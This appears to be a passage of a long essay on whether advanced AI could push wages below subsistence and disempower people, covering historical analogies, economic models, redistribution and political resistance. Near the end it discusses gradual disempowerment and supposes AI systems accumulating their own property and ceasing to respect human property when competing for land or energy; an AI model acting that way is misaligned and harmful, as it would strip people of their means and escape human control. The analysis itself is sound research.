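- **Property.** No horse owned a tractor or a share of the harvest, so the savings went to farmers and their customers. People own the companies that build AI, although many people own no shares at all.
- **Votes.** Horses could not demand a pension paid for by a tax on tractors, whereas voters can demand support for people who lose their jobs.
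- **Retraining.** A coachman could learn to drive a lorry, but his horse could not.
- **Control over reproduction.** Owners decided whether a horse had foals. People decide for themselves whether to have children, though poverty can limit that choice.

These differences are large, but being human does not guarantee all of them. Bengal's landless labourers could learn new trades and raise families, yet they owned almost nothing and had little influence over the governments that controlled relief. Retraining may also protect people less than it seems to. It has worked so far because each machine could do only some kinds of work, so displaced workers could usually enter another trade. Property and votes can support people who have no work, as long as the state still enforces property rights and answers to voters.

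### What Native American peoples lost and kept

The history of Native Americans shows how much a people can lose when a stronger group wants its land and can rewrite the rules of ownership. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) used treaties, court cases, government records and the archives of Native nations to compare tribes' historical and present-day lands across the contiguous US.

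The total area with a recorded tribal presence fell from about 7 million square kilometres to 427,000, a loss of 93.9%. Tribes often shared land, and the loss is 98.9% if each area counts once for every tribe that used it. About 42% of the tribes now have no land that the federal government or a state recognizes. Those that still have land hold, on average, 2.6% as much as before.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as historical territory if a tribe had land in any part of it, which may overstate the loss. Missing records have the opposite effect, because they leave out land that tribes once used. These errors are unlikely to change the overall result, since every tribe in the data that still has land has less than it used to.

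The tribes' new lands did not make up for the land they lost. The new lands were on average 239 kilometres from the old ones, but some of the Modoc people ended up in Oklahoma, more than 2,500 kilometres from their home in what is now California and Oregon. Compared with the old lands, the present-day lands have about two more days of extreme heat a year, get 23% less rain and snow, and are less likely to lie above oil and gas. They are also lower and flatter, which can make farming easier, but this is little help to people who have lost nearly all their land.

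Much of this happened through treaties and laws. Tribes gave up territory in treaties with the United States, and an 1887 law divided tribal land into individual plots. By a common estimate, tribes lost another 90 million acres under it. In Sen's terms, the tribes lost their endowment partly because a government they did not control changed what they could lawfully own.

Many tribal nations still govern themselves and deal with the United States as one government with another. Many also still claim ancestral land, and some may be able to recover parts of it from federal holdings. Their survival shows that a people can keep its identity and institutions after losing most of its territory, but the loss may still have been intolerable, especially for tribes that have no recognized land or no longer exist as separate groups.

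### How far these histories apply to AI

Each group lost a different combination of the four means to adapt.

| Group | Means lost | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | Part of their resources and, for some, the time to find good work | Other employers, savings and public benefits |
| Rural labourers in Bengal | The resources to buy food, and soon the time to wait for help | Food in Calcutta and other provinces, which many could not reach |
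| US horses | Their feed and shelter, once owners stopped paying for them, and most of their numbers | A few roles, such as racing |
| Native American peoples | Most of their land, many lives, and often any comparable place to go | Surviving nations with their own governments and some land |

The displaced workers are the most hopeful comparison, but most of them recovered by finding work that machines or foreign competitors had not taken, so we cannot infer from the studies what would happen if AI left no such work. The comparison may also be too pessimistic in one respect. Pennsylvania's steelworkers lost their jobs in a declining industry, whereas AI could make the whole economy much richer and leave more money to compensate people who lose their work.

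The Bengal famine of 1943 happened during a war, under a colonial government and, quite possibly, after a bad harvest. An economy run largely by AI might have none of these problems, and might produce far more food than people need. The comparison holds only if the price of something essential, such as land or energy, rises faster than people's incomes. An economic boom would not prevent that, and could cause it if the people or companies gaining most from AI bid up the price.

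Unlike horses, people start out owning the machines and running the governments, so a fall in the value of their work would not by itself take away their income. The comparison with horses fits better if most people own very little and lose political influence too.

Native Americans had no say in how Europe developed, and settlers arrived with armies and plans of their own. People are building AI and can still influence what it does and how quickly it spreads, so prevention is possible in a way it was not for Native Americans. But the comparison may be too reassuring in another respect, because settlers needed drinkable water, farmland and a tolerable climate just as the people they displaced did. AI systems need electricity and computer hardware, and would not themselves need the land to stay fit for people.

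## Could human work come to pay less than the cost of staying alive?

If AI systems could do every kind of work, and everyone still obeyed the law and respected property, people could go on selling their labour. But their pay might fall below the subsistence wage, the lowest pay that covers food and the other necessities for staying alive. Economists mostly argue about how much human work would pay, rather than whether any jobs would be left, because someone willing to work for almost nothing can nearly always find work.

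### What comparative advantage guarantees

People have a comparative advantage in making something if they give up less of other goods to make it than a trading partner would, even if the partner makes everything faster. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
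|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Sylvania needs 20 hours to make 30 buns, and in that time it could make 20 hot dogs. Freedonia needs 8 hours to make 30 buns, and in that time it could make about 13 hot dogs. Freedonia therefore gives up fewer hot dogs to make the same number of buns. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, they can swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each then has the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted. Compared with making everything themselves, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

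If Freedonia stands for AI and Sylvania for humanity, the example shows that people could gain from trading with AI systems that outperformed them at everything, but not that they would earn enough to live. Trade raises what a Sylvanian gets from ten hours of work from six hot dogs with buns to 6.7. If a person needs eight a day to survive, Sylvanians would still starve.

The example also counts only labour, as if meat and flour were free. If Sylvanians had to rent land for their pigs and wheat, and Freedonians could pay more for it, Sylvanians might lose even the six hot dogs they could make alone. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic depends on everyone's labour continuing to exist. For example, comparative advantage did not save farm horses.

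Another difference is that Freedonia has a limited number of workers, so it gains by leaving some hot dogs to Sylvania. A company that needs more AI workers can start more copies, as long as it has the hardware and electricity. Suppose an AI system does a job as well as a person does for $1 an hour. An employer who cares only about the result will not pay a person more than that. If food and shelter cost $3 for every hour worked, a person can have a job and still starve. The economist Anton Korinek explains in the lecture *The economics of transformative AI* that if a machine can do a job, competition pushes the worker's wage toward the cost of the machine.

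### Barnett's argument for very low wages

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, starts from the standard theory that employers in a competitive market pay workers the marginal product of labour, the extra output that one more worker adds. A second cook in a small kitchen may add a lot, but a tenth adds little, because the ovens are already in use. AGI that could replace people in any job would act like a huge increase in the number of workers. Unless equipment and technology kept up, each worker would add less and wages would fall.

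More ovens would help, and AI could build them. But production also needs fixed factors, such as land, which investment cannot multiply. Barnett uses a common textbook formula and leaves its exponents open. With illustrative numbers, it is

*Y* = *A* · *L*^0.6 · *K*^0.3 · *W*^0.1

where *Y* is output, *L* is labour (people and AI together), *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. The wage is the rate at which output rises with labour:

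wage = 0.6 · *A* · *K*^0.3 · *W*^0.1 / *L*^0.4

The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the amount of labour by 100.

| What grows | Output | Wage per worker | Rent per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour ×100 | ×16 | −84% | ×16 |
| Labour and capital ×100 | ×63 | −37% | ×63 |
| Labour and capital ×100, technology +58% | ×100 | No change | ×100 |
| Labour, capital and land ×100 | ×100 | No change | No change |

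If capital multiplies along with labour, wages fall much less. They would still fall by 37%, entirely because of the shortage of land, and a 58% improvement in technology would make up for that. Korinek puts technological progress since the Industrial Revolution at roughly 1.5 to 2% a year. At 2%, that improvement would take about 23 years, though AI might speed this up a great deal. AI might also keep multiplying. If labour and capital both doubled every year, technology would have to improve by about 7% a year just to keep wages level.

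Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years. After the Industrial Revolution, invention outpaced population growth and wages rose far above subsistence, and AI researchers could make invention faster still. But he doubts this could last forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once useful inventions ran out, additional AI workers would keep pushing wages down.

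In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting shortage of labor pushes wages back up. AI removes this floor on wages, because companies would keep adding AI workers as long as each one brought in more than it cost to run, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He did not calculate these odds from the formula. They allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. He stresses that he is not predicting starvation, since people could live on investments, welfare or charity.

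He has since restated the forecast about wages without giving new odds. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, potentially below subsistence, and most people to become much richer anyway. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in the optimistic part of that forecast. They concede that people who have only their wages to live on might starve, but consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies.

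### Why a steady wage can buy less food

The formula measures wages in output of all kinds, but people need food in particular. In the Bengal famine, labourers' money wages rose but bought much less rice. A wage measured in output can likewise rise while buying less food.

In the formula, each worker earns 0.6 · *Y*/*L* and each hectare of land earns its owner 0.1 · *Y*/*W*. Dividing the first by the second gives the amount of land that a wage can rent:

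wage / rent = 6 · *W*/*L*

The amount of land a wage can rent does not depend on technology or capital. With 100 times as many workers on the same land, it falls by 99%. In the third row of the table, technology has brought the wage, measured in output, all the way back to its original level, but someone whose yearly pay used to rent 100 hectares can now rent only one.

The effect of land rent on food prices depends on how much land each meal takes. If crop yields rose a hundredfold, one hectare would feed as many people as 100 hectares do now. If yields only doubled, rent would make food far more expensive. Growing food indoors saves land but takes energy, which AI systems also need. Korinek sees many reasons to expect wages to fall faster than energy prices, and notes that producing food takes a lot of energy. In such an economy, a worker might easily afford films, software and medical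 advice but not food.

However, cheap automated goods do not always drive up rents. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which automation makes some goods very cheap. If people then spend less on those goods overall, they have more left to bid for land, and its price rises. If they buy so much more that their total spending on the goods rises, they have less left for land, and its price falls. But the automated industry in this model uses no land, whereas Barnett worries that in the long run AI systems would compete with farms for it.

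### How wages could rise first and then collapse

Barnett's formula compares an economy before and after AI multiplies its labour. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition itself. They divide all work into small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computing a machine needs to do each task. In their model, machines take over the simplest tasks first, then increasingly complex ones.

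Early on, automation tends to raise wages, because machines make the economy more productive while people are still scarce in the tasks only they can do. But as machines take over more tasks, displaced workers crowd into those that remain. Past some threshold, there are more workers than those tasks need, so some have to compete directly with machines, and wages fall to what companies would pay for a machine to do the same work. In one simulation Korinek showed in his lecture, this happens when machines can do about 80% of tasks. Wages can then recover if some tasks still require people and companies build enough machines to make labour scarce again.

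Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | More every year, but never everything | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They rise, then collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, the hardest ones much later | They collapse, then recover |

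Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that in the baseline scenario, wages collapse before machines can do everything. Good wages in the first years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that wages will stay high, and forecasts that stop early may miss the fall. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* looks ahead to 2030. Compared with a world without AI, its most extreme scenario has 32% higher output, 11.5% lower pay in cognitive occupations, and faster growth in other wages. The lower pay would hurt many office workers, but their wages would still be far above subsistence.

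How far wages fall in Korinek and Suh's simulations is much less certain than whether they fall. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital does as much of any automated task as a unit of labour. If replacing one worker took a lot of expensive equipment, wages would settle at a higher level. Adding scarce minerals to the model makes the outlook for wages worse, while letting machines do research raises wages. Slower automation can bring workers large gains, but the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output.

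### Is AI a perfect substitute for people?

Barnett's formula counts an AI worker as the same number of human workers in every job. Some economists object that AI is unlikely to be better than people by the same factor at everything. Suppose an AI worker can do as much programming as 1,000 people but only as much nursing as two. A person who takes up nursing then frees half of an AI worker's time, enough to do the programming of 500 people. The more AI's advantage varies from job to job, the more there is to gain from dividing the work between people and AI.

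Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) accepts much of this. It argues that in the most straightforward models, wages rise once machines can do everything people can, as long as the machines' advantage is greater in some tasks than in others. Similarly, Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, even though everyone else greatly outnumbers them.

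New technology could also make people more productive. Food is much cheaper than it was in 1800, but farmers in rich countries earn far more because tractors and modern seeds let each of them produce so much more. People with AI systems might run laboratories or companies that would once have needed hundreds of employees. As long as people own the AI systems, they also receive the profits, and they may spend some of that money on things other people make.

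But producing more does not always mean earning more. If AI made nursing so plentiful that its price fell by 90%, a nurse who could treat five times as many patients would earn half as much as before. AI could also use the new tools, so a person running a company of AI workers would have to compete with companies run by AI managers.

The nursing example also depends on AI being scarce. Freeing half an AI worker is valuable only if starting another one is expensive. If a company can run a nursing robot for less than a nurse needs to live on, it has no reason to pay the nurse a living wage, however much better AI is at programming. Uneven abilities could protect wages while chips, robots and electricity remain expensive compared with what a person needs to live. That might last for decades, but comparative advantage does not guarantee it.

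### Work that people want other people to do

People sometimes want a human to do a job even when a machine does it better. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet people still follow human chess. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are much of what spectators pay for. A dying patient may want comfort from someone who can feel sympathy. Many people also believe a human should decide whether someone goes to prison, even if a machine would decide more fairly.

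Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. Spending on these jobs could be a small part of the economy. Suppose output starts at 100, of which workers receive 60. If AI multiplied labour and capital by 100, output would rise to about 6,300 under the earlier formula. If people spent 1% of this on human work, workers would receive 63, slightly more than before.

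Forethought shows that the share could in theory be far larger. In its example, people would get ten times as much satisfaction from unlimited machine-made goods as from unlimited human services. But as machine-made goods become plentiful, each additional one adds almost no satisfaction. Human services stay scarce, so people spend nearly all their money on them.

Forethought nevertheless expects labour's share of income to approach zero in the long run, partly because people would also want to spend money on other scarce things, such as natural beaches and historical artifacts. Countries in an arms race might keep buying weapons however many they had. Time is scarce too. An hour at a concert with human musicians can't be spent on machine-made entertainment, which might be so much better that people would turn down the concert even if it were free. The arts, entertainment and recreation now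 make up only 1.1% of the US economy, and wages in these industries amount to less than 0.6% of the economy.

Tastes may change as well. Few patients would insist on a human doctor if an AI system were much more likely to save their lives. Much of the money might also go to a few star performers, which would raise the average wage without helping most workers buy food. Even if everyone received an equal share of the 63, land rent would have risen 63-fold, so the same pay would buy much less food.

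### Pay tied to the cost of computing

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about average pay in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, as with producing food and energy, and "supplementary" if it doesn't, as with crafts or hospitality. As computing power grows, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may be left entirely to people because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

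Once computers can do a job, an employer can choose between hiring a person and using more computing power, so a worker is worth the computing power that he or she saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

*Y* = *P* · (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *P* is the output from each unit of computing power. Someone who would take *h* units to replace earns *P* · *h*. People in supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than the computing power to replace them would cost, because companies would otherwise automate it.

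Pay could therefore hold steady while workers' share of income fell toward zero. Suppose it would take one unit of computing power to replace each of 100 workers, and each unit produces $100,000 a year.

| Computing power | Total income | Pay per worker | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $20 million | $100,000 | 50% |
| 9,900 units | $1 billion | $100,000 | 1% |

The real share could become much smaller. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would provide less than one part in 10^26 of the total. In a version of the model where AI also does scientific research, each unit of computing power produces more as knowledge grows, so pay would rise too, although workers' share would still shrink toward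 zero.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before AGI, they would produce as much as they did then. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must already add at least that much outside the zone. Since competitive employers pay workers what they add to output, their wages must be at least as high as before AGI.

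The proof covers the total, so some workers could still lose a great deal. If advances in software set the pace of automation, people's pay could drop suddenly when AI learned the last task that only they could do. If a shortage of computing power set the pace, the change would be more gradual.

Restrepo's starting point also differs from today's economy, because the proof compares a world with AGI to one in which computers do no work at all. Thompson and colleagues question whether workers would also gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research finding that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs, and they call the benefits to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo suggests.

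### Whether land and energy are scarce

People in a zone without AI would still need farmland and energy. Restrepo's proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that if other resources are also limited, people in the zone have to compete for them with the AI economy, and the argument no longer holds. Thompson and colleagues call Restrepo's assumption strong. They write that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy, as well as labour, to produce his results.

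Restrepo expects the harm to be limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he adds, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But someone who has only a wage could still lose. In the earlier example, where labour and capital grow a hundredfold and technology does not change, this combined income rises almost tenfold because income from land grows from 10 to 631, while human workers' total pay falls by 37%, from 60 to 38.

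Barnett and Restrepo therefore disagree mainly about what will be scarce, and less about how wages work. If AI could multiply land and energy as fast as it multiplied workers and machines, wages in Barnett's formula would not fall. Otherwise, Restrepo's proof would no longer rule out a fall in wages.

Current figures support Restrepo. Mining, for example, makes up only 1.2% of the US economy, according to Forethought. If the exponent on land in the formula were 0.02 instead of 0.1, multiplying labour and capital by 100 would cut wages by about 9%, not 37%. But the formula assumes that land always earns the same share of income. If producers could not easily use less land or energy, the owners of these resources would take a growing share as everything else multiplied. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the main bottleneck, and most people lived close to subsistence. Korinek thinks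 energy or certain rare minerals might be the next bottleneck, but says no candidate clearly stands out.

Shortages of land and energy are unlikely to push wages below subsistence within a few years, because building enough AI systems to cause them would take time. A sudden fall is more likely to happen because AI spreads faster than companies can build the equipment that makes labour valuable, a race that Korinek and Suh describe. Over a century, wages could plausibly fall below subsistence if AI systems keep multiplying until land or energy runs short. Landowners would then be rich, and people with only their work to sell could go hungry even if everyone obeyed the law.

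## Could people live on property or public support instead of wages?

Retired people in rich countries already live on savings, property and public pensions instead of wages, and most of them eat well although few employers would pay much for their work. If human work came to pay less than the cost of staying alive, younger people would need such an income too. That would take an economy productive enough to support everyone, and courts and governments that kept honouring people's claims on its output.

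### How much of the world's output would feed everyone?

The world economy already produces enough to support everyone. It produces roughly $200 trillion of goods and services a year, or about $24,000 per person, after adjusting for price differences between countries. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. The table shows the yearly cost of paying all 8.2 billion people that much, or a less meagre $10 a day.

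| Payment to each person | Yearly cost | Share of output today | Share if output grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a day | $9 trillion | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| $10 a day | $30 trillion | 15% | 1.5% |

The last column assumes that necessities keep their present prices. If scarce land and energy made them ten times as expensive, the shares would only return to 4.5% and 15%. For comparison, the United States spends about 5% of its output on Social Security, its public pension.

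People without wages could live on dividends from shares, rent from land, or a basic income, which is a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimated what it would take for AI profits to fund a payment of 11% of US output, or roughly $10,000 per person. If the public captured about 15% of those profits, AI would have to make automated tasks five to seven times as productive as automation makes them now. If the public captured a third, about three times would be enough. Nationalizing AI companies completely would reduce the required productivity further, but by much less than the increase from 15% to a third. Nayebi assumes that some tasks still need people, so the model describes the transition to full automation better than full automation itself.

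Taxes could also protect workers during the transition. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises some workers' pay and cuts others'. Total output grows, so a transfer from the first group to the second can leave both better off than before. However, the tax has to take a growing share of the first group's pay as AI spreads.

### Who owns capital today

Most people could not live on what they own. By common estimates, the poorest half of the world's adults have about 2% of its wealth, and the richest tenth have about three-quarters. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of people in the United States have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares at all.

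Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth, whereas no country has recorded an income Gini above 0.63.

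Owning a home offers less security than it seems to. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Its value comes mostly from the building and from being near other people, and very little from the land itself. The price of a median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Governments would therefore have to tax capital, which Trammell and Patel think might become easier for two reasons. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start companies, but this incentive would matter less if AI did the work. Voters also tend to find inherited fortunes less fair than high wages.

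But investors can move their capital to avoid a tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax on capital, so the investor puts all new money into the other. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At a 100% return, which might be possible in an economy where robots build robots, it takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would have to coordinate their taxes just when each had the most to gain by undercutting the others.

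Land cannot move abroad, so it is easier to tax. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. A tax that took all of that income would raise roughly enough to pay the $3 a day in the table.

The arithmetic for the whole world also leaves out borders. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones largely by putting cheap labour to better use, which they could no longer do if labour lost its value. A country with few factories, data centres or shares in foreign companies would have little to tax, and its people would depend on support from voters in other countries. Rich countries have never shared nearly as much of their income with foreigners as with their own citizens.

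### Why states and markets have served people

A government that can afford to feed everyone may choose not to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and markets have served people partly because they needed people to function. If AI removes that need, people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system seizes power.

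States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that wanted a productive economy had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a willing army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Markets have also depended on people. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by doing work that companies need.

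With capable enough AI, a government could collect its taxes from AI companies, run its offices with software and police its streets with machines. It would then lose little if its citizens were poor or badly educated. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that kept people in charge might lose customers to one that did not, and a country that limited its use of AI might fall behind its rivals.

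According to Kulveit and colleagues, public support would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Today the government depends on citizens for much of its revenue. If it taxed AI companies and paid everyone a basic income, citizens would depend on the government just when it had stopped needing them.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they no longer work or serve in armies, yet democracies rarely cut their pensions. But pensioners vote, and younger workers defend pensions because they expect to need them. In an automated economy, nearly every voter would live on property or public support, so public support should be safe as long as elections determine what governments do. People disagree about whether elections would keep that power.

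### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep or raise their living standards but lose their share of influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, even in a rich economy. Comfort without influence may or may not be a harm in itself, but losing influence can also lead to poverty.

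Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income equal to 20% of average income, and raises it by 3% a year while the economy grows by 20% a year. After 20 years the payment is 80% higher, but average income is 38 times as high, so the payment has fallen to less than 1% of average income. People living on it are better off if food and housing cost the same as before. But if land rents have kept pace with average income, the payment covers the rent on only about a twentieth as much land as it used to.

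In the first route to absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. In much the same way, Bengal's labourers could no longer afford enough food when wartime spending drove up the price of rice.

The second route is through supply chains, where companies might stop maintaining the farms, factories and transport that people rely on if serving AI businesses paid better. This is less likely to happen by itself and depends largely on the first route. If people went on spending as much as before, food producers would still have their customers, and would leave them only if somebody offered more for the same land, electricity or machines.

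The third is that markets could become too fast and complicated for people to take part in or for governments to regulate. People can still own things without trading, however. Anyone with shares in a fund that holds every company can collect dividends without making any decisions. But owners who cannot follow what their companies are doing have to trust the AI systems that run those companies.

The owners would be worse off if AI systems came to control their own earnings. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes an economy in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate so much of their own that the human share falls toward zero. If humans and AI systems then competed for energy, land or minerals, the AI systems might stop respecting human property, in which case neither company shares nor a basic income would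 protect anyone.

In the past, property owners usually lost influence before they lost their comforts. England's landed aristocrats were rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began, but industrial entrepreneurs overtook them. The aristocrats did not go hungry, because the state kept enforcing their rents. But Native American tribes lost nearly all their land when they faced a government that wanted it and was not accountable to them.

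### What governments do with oil money

Some governments already get most of their money from oil instead of their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them with a future government funded by AI revenue, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their rulers have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong for at least Oman, where 159 of every thousand children born died young in 1971, but only 9 did by 2010.

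Equatorial Guinea's people fared very differently from Oman's, though the two countries had about the same resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Each had one autocrat in power since the 1970s. But in Equatorial Guinea, 109 of every thousand children still died in 2010, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) explains such differences by the threats that rulers face. Rebels challenged Oman's monarchy in the 1960s and 1970s, and the ruling elite used schools, clinics and other benefits to win the population over. The rulers did not need these people's work, but supported them because they might otherwise have joined a revolt. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict while a small share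 can trigger it, and that direct payments to people prevent it best.

Norway shares its oil wealth without any such threat. Its public fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen and helps pay for public services. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. In 2019 the economists Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for today's democracies, if AI income affects them as oil income did.

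A government can cut even a popular payment. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 oil revenue fell and the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court later ruled that the cut was legal.

Governments also decide who counts as a citizen, so people who live on a state's payments can lose them if the state revokes their citizenship. Only about 1.5 million of Kuwait's 4.5 million residents are citizens, and the state reserves its most generous benefits for them. In June 2026 it revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), and in October it did the same to another 415 (Al-Monitor, *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues*, 2026). Kuwait says these people had obtained their citizenship by fraud.

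How much of this would carry over to AI is unclear. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about AI and the incentives of the powerful, objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. Oil states also still need citizens and foreigners to run ministries, hospitals and armies, and their governments know that the oil may run out. A government with AI revenue and AI staff might have neither of these reasons to keep its people healthy and loyal.

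### Would people fight back in time?

People would probably resist this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that speeds up disempowerment. He argues that their scenario treats society as passive and largely leaves out conflict, political movements and other feedback that could slow or reverse the trend.

New technology has often provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios use AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the Luddites. Countries would respond differently. The European Union's labour protections and social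 security might soften the loss of jobs, and China's government could control how companies use AI.

People may even act before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of extremely capable AI changes society enough to redirect AI development. A warning about disempowerment could then help prevent it, because people who believed the warning would vote, organize or regulate to stop it.

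This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable. It is a weaker reason to expect that people would win a struggle that began after AI had taken over much of their work, because much of their power to resist comes from that work.

| Form of pressure | Why it works now | If AI no longer needs human labour |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers lose output | They lose almost nothing |
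| Boycotts | Companies lose customers | The effect shrinks with people's share of spending |
| Soldiers and police refusing orders | Rulers cannot enforce their will alone | Machines may carry out the orders |
| Votes and lawsuits | Officials obey the result | They still work if officials still obey |
| Riots and sabotage | Damage is costly and hard to prevent | Damage is still costly, but AI surveillance may prevent more of it |

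The screenwriters won because studios needed scripts. The Luddites had less leverage. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that nobody can predict how such conflicts would end, and that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order for decades. He also warns that societies' past success in correcting course may partly reflect survivorship bias.

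Other replies rely on voting. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI systems, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to elect representatives, tax AI and regulate it. That is true under present law, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that officials would keep following voters' wishes once they no longer needed voters in order to govern.

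Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive after labour loses its value. In their view, people can get power from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and technology may spread the ability to destroy widely. Relying on this is uncomfortable, since a capacity for destruction large enough to frighten a government could also kill many people. They also compare political power to physical fitness. When work stopped keeping people fit, some started going to the gym, and a society could likewise take deliberate steps to keep power widely shared.

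### Payments or a share of the capital

Recent proposals differ in whether people would receive money or own part of what produces it. Growiec and colleagues compare several of them and ask which would still reduce inequality once AI did all essential work. They reason that AI software can be copied onto any suitable hardware, so physical capital, such as chips and robots, would be scarce. Its owners would receive nearly all income, and only policies that reached that income would still reduce inequality.

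| Policy | What people get | Effect under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Equal shares that they cannot sell | Lasting |
| Tax on capital | A basic income | Lasting if the payment rises with capital income |
| Auction of permits to build chips and robots | A dividend from the sales | Lasting, and harder to evade than a tax |
| Tax on land or energy | A basic income | Probably weaker |
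| Tax on consumption | A basic income | Weaker |
| Tax on the use of AI models | A basic income | Fades away |

A tax on AI use could raise useful revenue early on, but that revenue would shrink as software became so plentiful that it earned only a tiny share of total income.

Under basic capital, people's income would rise automatically as capital grew. Under a basic income, a small group would still own the capital and would have a reason to move it abroad or lobby for slower increases in the payment. Basic capital works only if people cannot sell their shares, because otherwise the poorest might sell first and have nothing to live on later.

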